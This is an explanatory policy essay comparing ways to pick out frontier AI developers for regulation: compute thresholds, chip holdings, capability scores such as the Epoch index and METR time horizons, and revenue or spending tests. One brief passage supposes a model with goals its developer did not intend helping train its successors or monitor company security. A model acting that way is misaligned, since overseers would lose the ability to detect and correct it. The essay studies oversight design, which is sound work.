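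OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it uses more compute to answer each question, and none of this extra compute counts as training compute. o1-mini was an early problem for compute thresholds because it did well despite being the small, cheap version. It scored 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The full-size o1 scored 142.7 three months later. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, the gap between o1-mini and o1 amounts to about five months of progress.

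Reasoning also means a model's capability isn't fixed when training ends. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how AI agents' test results change when testers let them use more compute. Two customers can therefore get different levels of capability from the same model, depending on how much each spends on compute.

Reinforcement learning has had a similar effect. Kaplan's data show this by comparing two measures. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, covering what the finished model can do. These are the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

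| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The companies measure loss on different texts, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared with an Anthropic one.)

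OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model with clearly better pretraining, scored 12 points below o3. Pretraining, the stage to which the scaling laws apply, therefore did not separate the strong models from the weaker ones. Loss is not a count of operations, however, and these figures don't show how much compute each model used. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data the same way and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other work done after pretraining.

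The state laws and the EU count the operations used for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting anything after pretraining, partly because the later stages usually took only about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Yet they also cited estimates that these stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a developer could use 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 1% for improvements, and the model would perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, though its official total would be 1.01 × 10^25. Counting the later stages closes very little of that gap, because each operation in them can add far more capability than one in pretraining.

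Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the law counts only the compute used to train the small model, the total leaves out the compute that went into the larger one.

Caputo argued early in 2025 that while progress depended on enormous training runs, there were only a few important developers, and regulators could find them by following scarce chips and electricity. If reasoning and similar methods took over, he expected many more companies to build frontier models, using a wider range of methods. He thought pretraining might be stalling because developers were running short of text. One estimate put the world's supply at around 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), of which leading models were using about 15 trillion.

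Progress in pretraining has since recovered. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term investments in research and compute. Large runs may therefore matter more than they did in 2024. A threshold of 10^26 is still a poor way to identify the riskiest developers, because Anthropic's pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, and most of the models it released that year were under the threshold.

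### What counts as training

Even a regulator that trusts training compute has to decide which operations to include. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for being cheap. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but V3 was trained partly by distillation from another of the company's models, DeepSeek-R1. Including the cost of developing R1 would make V3 much more expensive, though nobody outside the company can say by how much because DeepSeek didn't publish that cost.

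The same choice arises when counting operations. On a plain reading, the US laws would leave out a teacher model's operations. The EU counts operations used to generate synthetic data, so its total for V3 would include those R1 used to produce examples, though perhaps not those used to train R1.

Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computation a project uses, including versions they abandon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended counting only the end-to-end training of the final model. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 operations each and keeps the best. The developer would count 4 × 10^25 operations under the Forum's method, which is below the US threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 under Casper and colleagues' method, which is above it.

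Casper and colleagues propose two exemptions. Developers would not have to count resources that others have made freely available, such as a public dataset, or work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data. A developer could abuse the first exemption by publishing its own half-trained model, then downloading it and counting only the rest of the training. To prevent this, regulators could count anything that the developer itself had released within, say, the previous six months. A developer could abuse the second by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised account that auditors can examine.

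They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either would trigger the rules. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot of it. With only one threshold, a developer could shift its project towards the other kind of data to stay under it.

Heim and Koessler considered the exact method of counting training compute unimportant because training runs were growing so fast. At fourfold growth a year, compute doubles every six months, so if two methods differ by a factor of two, the next model will pass the threshold on either one within six months. But if developers can stay at the frontier for years with runs just below 10^26 operations, whether the law covers them may depend on the counting method.

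### Who has the chips

Compute access avoids some of these problems. It applies to the whole company, however the company divides its work between a teacher model, a failed experiment and the final run. Company E can keep every run below 10^26, but it still needs chips for research. Despite his doubts about training compute, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

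The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates the computing capacity available to five leading developers at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in Nvidia H100 chips, converting other chips according to their speed. Epoch AI describes the estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

| Company | Estimated capacity, in H100 equivalents | Who owns and uses it |
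|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly in its own data centres |
| Google | About 5 million owned | Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half |
| Meta | About 2.3 million owned | Perhaps half went to frontier AI |

These quantities are far larger than a single training run needs. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in three months. OpenAI had more than fifty times as many, and could in principle have done this in under two days. A threshold on access could therefore be high enough to exclude almost everyone and still include all five companies, even if one of them kept each training run small.

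Access is much less useful for ranking the five. Google and Meta own the most computing power, but Epoch AI cautions that the developers with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models. Anthropic's models were close to the most capable, with perhaps a fifth of the capacity that Google owned. The five together used less than half of the world's working AI chips, so a search for large holdings would turn up many organisations that don't build frontier models.

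### Rented, idle and unrelated capacity

A register of who owns chips would understate the computing power available to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, because they rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its larger neighbour, for up to $15 billion a year. The register would list Colossus 1 under xAI, even though Anthropic is using it. To rank developers accurately, a regulator would need the rental contracts and would have to update the ranking each time a contract changed hands.

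Even with the contracts, it is debatable which company some of the compute should be attributed to. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own machines. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control the machines. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. They belong in the total if the purpose is to measure how widely OpenAI's models are used, but they don't indicate how large a model OpenAI could train.

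Sales figures also overstate what companies can use at any given time. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two, which would leave between a fifth and two fifths idle. A company that had just bought 500,000 chips would rank high by purchases, perhaps months before it could train anything on them.

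Much of the computing capacity in use has nothing to do with frontier AI. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own Gemini models. Some of the rest runs recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos and advertisements people see. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half its capacity for recommender systems and half for frontier AI. Recommender systems may do harm, but of a different kind from help with a biological weapon, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn little from Meta's total capacity.

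### Tiers of access

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, as Caputo describes it, divided countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. Close US allies could import them without restriction. Most other countries faced a cap, which Caputo gives as 50,000 chips, but a company there could import more if it met demanding security requirements. Countries in the last tier, such as China, could import practically none. A company's access therefore depended first on its country and then on its own security. The rule also restricted the export of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it called "controlled models". The Trump administration has since rescinded the rule.

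The rule was not meant to pick out the riskiest developers and could not have done so. The most advanced ones were mostly in the United States, where it did not limit their chips. In the middle tier, a telecoms company and an ambitious AI laboratory in the same country would have shared one cap. The exception for secure companies was closer to an assessment of the organisation itself, but it rewarded protecting chips from theft or diversion. A company can do this well and still train a dangerous model on those chips.

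More recent proposals would have companies reveal how they use their compute. The experts Governor Newsom convened in 2026 recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a laboratory divides its compute. With this breakdown, a regulator could separate frontier research from advertising and cloud customers, and notice a build-up of research capacity at a company like E even if no single run was large. Companies would have some latitude in labelling their work, so someone would have to check the labels. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data for this purpose.

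## Do measured capabilities pick them out better?

A regulator that doubts training compute is a good indicator of risk can test the models directly. It would then rank organisations by the score of the best model each one has, released or not. The scores could come from a general index that combines many tests or from a measure of how long a task a model can complete. They could also come from tests of a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or automating AI research.

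### A general index

Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have been tested on all 41, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a plain average would overrate a model tested only on the easy ones.

The index therefore estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

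1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points better should score 73% and a model 10 points worse should score 27%. Software then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results. Two models that never took the same test still end up on one scale, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

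*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports that estimated capabilities rise linearly over time, even though the calculation doesn't use dates or compute. This is some evidence that the scale measures something real.

These are Epoch AI's scores for each company's best model released by 2 August 2026. The last column converts the gap to the leader into months, at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

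| Company | Best model | Score (90% range) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 7 |
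| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 (147.2–151.9) | 11 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 17 |

The order differs a lot from a ranking by chips. Google owned the most computing power of the five American companies compared earlier, but it comes fifth on this index, behind two Chinese companies. The exact places mean little, because less than a point separates Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, and each score has an error range of about four points. The index can support a few broad tiers, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top one and Mistral well below the rest.

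### Task length and dangerous abilities

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and checks whether each attempt succeeds. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the stricter 80% horizon, read off the same curve, to anyone deciding how much work to hand to an agent without review.

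The two horizons can be far apart. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from the same month, had horizons of 6 hours 30 minutes and 47 minutes. On the Epoch index, however, the OpenAI model scored slightly higher, 156.2 to 155.0, so which company ranked first would depend on whether a regulator used that index or METR's horizons.

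Long software tasks matter for risk because an agent that can complete them can probably also help automate AI research or carry out a long cyberattack. Other tests measure dangerous abilities more directly. A cyberattack test typically gives the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and checks whether it can break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A biology test might give the model laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists.

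These test results are harder to compare across companies, because developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind each apply their own thresholds. Outside testing is also uneven. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had established relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Moonshot and Alibaba, third and fourth on the general index, could therefore be missing from a ranking by dangerous capabilities.

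### The case for testing capability

A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack measures something much closer to the harm than a count of the operations used to train it. The result also doesn't depend on how the model gained its abilities. Company E, which stays just under the compute threshold, would rank near the top on any capability index. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were also under that threshold, yet Anthropic led the Epoch index in August.

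Testing also identifies small models that have become capable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 in April 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with more than eleven times as many parameters, scored 129 in July 2024.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests, so a general index could miss it. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, with any one of them enough to bring a system into scope.

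### Problems with relying on tests

Test results are available only after training, but this matters less for ranking organisations than for regulating single models, since most leading developers already have a model that a regulator can test. A company whose last model was among the best will probably build another good one. Testers can also extrapolate to a company's future models, as METR did when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, drawing on private statements from OpenAI about its plans. A new company whose first model is dangerous has no earlier model to test, and compute is a better way to spot such a company in advance.

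Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Better instructions, better software tools and more computing per question can all raise a score. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computing on each answer than GPT-5.5, scores three points higher on the Epoch index, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. A regulator can reduce the problem by fixing a testing budget for every company and then running a second test with a much larger one. Even so, a low score shows only that these testers could not get more out of the model with this budget, and attackers may have more time.

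A more awkward problem is the incentive that the tests create. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that if a bad result triggers new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. It could skip the test, run it half-heartedly or define the danger so narrowly that the model passes. The best remedy is to base the duty to test on something other than the results. The EU's duty, for example, normally follows from training compute, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. A regulator could also place any untested model in the top tier until its developer produces results.

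Independent testers help too, but they have their own incentives. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. That pressure would be weaker if testers were paid by insurers or regulators instead of the companies they test, but there is little evidence yet on how well such arrangements work.

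Tests also stop separating the leading models once they all score close to 100%. The Epoch index addresses this by adding harder benchmarks and linking them to the old ones. Tests of dangerous abilities are more difficult to replace, and without a replacement a developer may have to rely on softer evidence. Anthropic has described its tests of automated AI research as close to saturation, and its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

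### Models the public cannot test

A ranking based on public models leaves out those that a company restricts or keeps to itself. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so good at cyberattack and defence, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Other models are available only to the company's own staff, who may be using them to build the next ones.

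The most detailed outside look at such models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

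The main calculation used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. These are its main estimates, alongside an earlier one from Anthropic:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's figure, with those models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
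| METR's figures under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's figure when it included all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's help alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

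The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving fastest, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

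Someone with only public models would have missed part of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public scores were compatible with a single jump when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and no other change in pace, but that the internal scores rule this out. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is still small compared with the error range, so the unreleased models changed the estimated pace only modestly.

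Unreleased models probably matter more for a company's place in the ranking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three (Models 2, 3 and 4) that finished training between July and October. Suppose a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one. If scores rise 14 points a year, its public score would be almost five points too low, which is nearly the whole gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. At twice that pace, it would be more than nine points too low. Two companies that hold their models back for different lengths of time could easily appear in the wrong order.

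Published statements are an imperfect substitute for access. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a threshold depends on a number this uncertain, the company that calculates it has plenty of room to arrive at a figure on the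 side of the threshold that suits it.

The public cannot check METR's conclusions properly either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This worry is reasonable but also self-serving. A regulator with a legal right to the full report could see the evidence without publishing it.

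METR's assessment can't rank Anthropic against its rivals, because it covered only one company. A ranking that used it would also penalise Anthropic for allowing the assessment. Comparable access to several companies seems possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. But companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline to take part in a voluntary exercise.

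### A threshold that follows the best models

A regulator with good scores must still choose a cutoff, and a fixed cutoff takes in more companies every year. In August 2025, only OpenAI had a model that scored 150 or more on the Epoch index. A year later, ten of the eleven companies in the table above had one.

Several proposals would update the definition of a frontier model as the technology advances. Sexton defines frontier models as the most capable at a given time and wants Congress to adopt a definition that officials can update, ideally one based on capability. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, would have CAISI, the US testing body, write one with industry. The paper warns that the 10^26 compute threshold, which lawmakers meant for a handful of models, could cover more than 200 by 2030. Neither proposal gives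 a formula for the definition.

The choice of companies can look arbitrary when it isn't based on measured capabilities. Sexton's memo names seven frontier models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4, which both scored about 149 on the Epoch index. It leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was already available and scored 151. It includes a Mistral model, although the best Mistral model in the August table was far behind the others.

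Brundage and colleagues give a more precise definition, counting a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly requires a model to outperform everything that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

The Epoch scores show how such a rule might work. In mid-August 2026, the best model at least a year old was GPT-5, so the line would have been its score of 150. Ten of the eleven companies would have cleared it, Thinking Machines by only 0.2 points. With a six-month cutoff, the line would have been 156.2, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba would have cleared that, so Google would have dropped out of the top tier.

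Another problem with a relative line is that its scope changes with the pace of progress. If the best model of August 2025 had scored 160, only Anthropic and OpenAI would have cleared the line a year later. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, while faster progress would bring in many more. A company also cannot know in advance where the line will be, because that depends on what its rivals release. Compute and revenue are cruder measures but more predictable, which is one reason laws use them.

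Brundage and colleagues use the definition to decide who needs an audit and how thorough it should be. They propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible. The first, roughly the best current practice, would apply to frontier AI in general. The second would apply to the companies closest to the state of the art, whose auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

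They expect any threshold to make mistakes in both directions, forcing needless audits on some companies and missing others that are dangerous. A low threshold could also create more demand than good auditors can meet, and so encourage quick, poor audits. Letting technically expert regulators grant exemptions quickly could help limit the damage. So could making sure that officials can change the threshold, since a measure that works now may not work in a year.

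### Older models that are still dangerous

A relative line can release a model from scrutiny even though the model hasn't changed. By early December 2026, the best model at least a year old was Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 153.1, so GPT-5, at 150, is now below the line. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as "High capability" in 2025, and it could help someone planning an attack as much today as it could then.

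Defenders of a relative line can reply that an old model adds little danger once better ones are widely available. This is true if the newer models are just as easy to misuse. But if they have strong safeguards and the old one does not, an attacker will choose the old one. The reply also fails if the newer models are available only to vetted customers. The problem is worst for models that people can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies and others can remove the safety training cheaply.

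Applying the tier to the whole company solves part of this. OpenAI would stay in the top tier because of its newer models, and its duties could cover GPT-5 as well. But a company that falls behind would leave the tier, and the tier's duties would no longer cover its old models. Thinking Machines would have qualified for the tier in August with Inkling-Small and dropped out by late November unless it had released a better model.

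A regulator could instead use two lines. A relative line would decide which companies get the most intensive scrutiny, such as a full audit. A fixed line, based on tests of dangerous abilities, would keep basic duties on any model that crossed it, however old the model became. The fixed line would cover more companies each year, as the one at 150 did, so its duties would have to be light enough for a small office to enforce on dozens of them. Reporting misuse and maintaining safeguards might be light enough, but a yearly audit probably would not.

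## Do revenue and spending say anything about risk?

Unlike training compute and test scores, revenue and spending describe a company rather than a model. Most US schemes already use a financial test, but mainly to decide how much to require of a developer that has passed a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and use a company's spending to decide whether rules for frontier AI apply to it at all.

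### The case for starting with the company

Their argument, published in July 2025, begins with risks that don't come from any model's properties, such as the theft of training methods and sabotage by insiders. A developer might also quietly scrap an internal check meant to prevent such failures. Rules about models would not cover any of these risks.

Other risks arise from how a company combines its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator testing each model separately could miss the danger of using them together. A developer could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each well under any compute threshold, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A fault can also spread inside a company, for example if a model with goals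 its developer didn't intend helps train its successors or monitor the company's security.

Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that risk comes from the interaction of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so this is not independent support.

The next premise is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. A rule based on a property of models may need revising whenever developers find a new way to train them, and lawyers must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A rule for companies avoids that question, and could require each company to report major new capabilities at regular intervals and any big decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators, most of whom are generalists, to follow changes in company spending more easily than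 changes in training methods.

Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule could cover a well-funded new laboratory before it has trained a model. Only spending on broad, general-purpose models counts, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and leave open whether to count all research spending or only spending on computing.

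They compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, partly because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Widely used AI systems are more like bank products, since attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them and developers have to keep monitoring them.

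The comparison is a good argument for rules that cover a whole company's conduct, but a weaker one for choosing the companies by their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these are separate choices. They describe a possible intermediate step, in which a law uses training compute to select companies and then regulates everything they do. The state laws already work partly this way. So the risks of theft, sabotage and internal use are not enough to show whether $1 billion of research spending is a better trigger than 10^26 operations.

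OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the leading developers in 2023 and still are, although they have replaced their models many times. But their finances have changed enormously, so the claim that companies change slowly is only partly true. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. If revenue grows this fast, a dollar threshold could need revising as often as a compute threshold.

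### DeepSeek and the small-company problem

A month before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, Bommasani and colleagues advised California against generic thresholds based on company size. They argued that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models, and that size thresholds could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Bommasani had already rejected company properties as a basis for tiers in a 2023 essay for Stanford CRFM, for much the same reasons.

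Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a draft of the California report, also preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. They think these models pose a special problem because of the models' own characteristics, not those of their creators. This contradicts Ball and Ramakrishnan's starting point, though the two sides may partly be thinking of different harms, since whether a model can help with a biological weapon depends on the model, while how well it is protected against theft depends on the company.

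The objection is strongest against headcount. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026), about as many as a large hospital. Its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, while its revenue over the preceding twelve months had grown by about 1,200%.

DeepSeek is a better test case now than in 2025 because some of its finances have leaked. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* puts its net loss for the same period at about 715 million yuan. Together, these imply costs of roughly 1.19 billion yuan ($177 million), or about $300 million a year. The estimate is rough, partly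 because accountants spread the cost of any chips a company buys over several years.

On these figures, DeepSeek was far below both the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold, even if it spent all its money on research. Yet its best model scored 154.4 on the Epoch index in August, about the same as Google's and Meta's. The California report's objection therefore applies to AI spending as well as to the generic measures it criticised.

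Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would cover too few companies if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers. They suggest that a second set of company-based rules might work if there were only a few, but with many, they would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

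DeepSeek may soon be too big to serve as the example. It raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, its first money from outside investors, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). By September its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. If it earned at that rate from August to December, its calendar-year revenue would be about $490 million, just under the states' threshold. It could well pass both financial tests in 2027, two years after its R1 model made it famous.

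The other half of the objection, about large firms that only experiment with AI, is easier to answer. A regulator can count AI spending instead of total revenue, so that a carmaker with $100 billion in sales and a $50 million AI budget is not covered. It can also add a compute test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), does both. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

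Adding a second condition can remove developers from the list but can't add any that the first condition missed. ARI's spending threshold is low enough that DeepSeek might meet it. Whether the proposal would cover DeepSeek depends on how much of its budget the company spends on training and whether any of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### What revenue measures

Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that a company with substantial sales can hire lawyers and accountants, while a start-up that spends heavily on training may have little money left to do so. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such start-ups. Some of the thresholds they favour are extremely high, including one of $100 billion in revenue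 from a Texas proposal. Anthropic, which led the Epoch index in August, would almost certainly fall below that threshold for 2026.

They also admit that revenue can overstate how much money an AI company can spare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue but an operating loss of $567 million. It could pay for an audit, but so could a company with no revenue and several billion dollars from investors.

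Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is such a company. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had no product when Nvidia bought a substantial stake in July 2026. The company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. A month later, it had raised a total of $7 billion and still had not released a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). If it trained a model above 10^26 operations before it had any sales, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would put it in their lowest tier.

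A laboratory without customers avoids some risks, because the public can't misuse a model without access to it. But someone can still steal the model, and staff can still use it to build other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise these risks, and revenue is a poor guide to them.

Anthropic's 2024 revenue would also have fallen below the states' $500 million threshold. Its revenue rose 1,089% to $4.59 billion in 2025, which implies about $386 million the year before. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored slightly above GPT-4o on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

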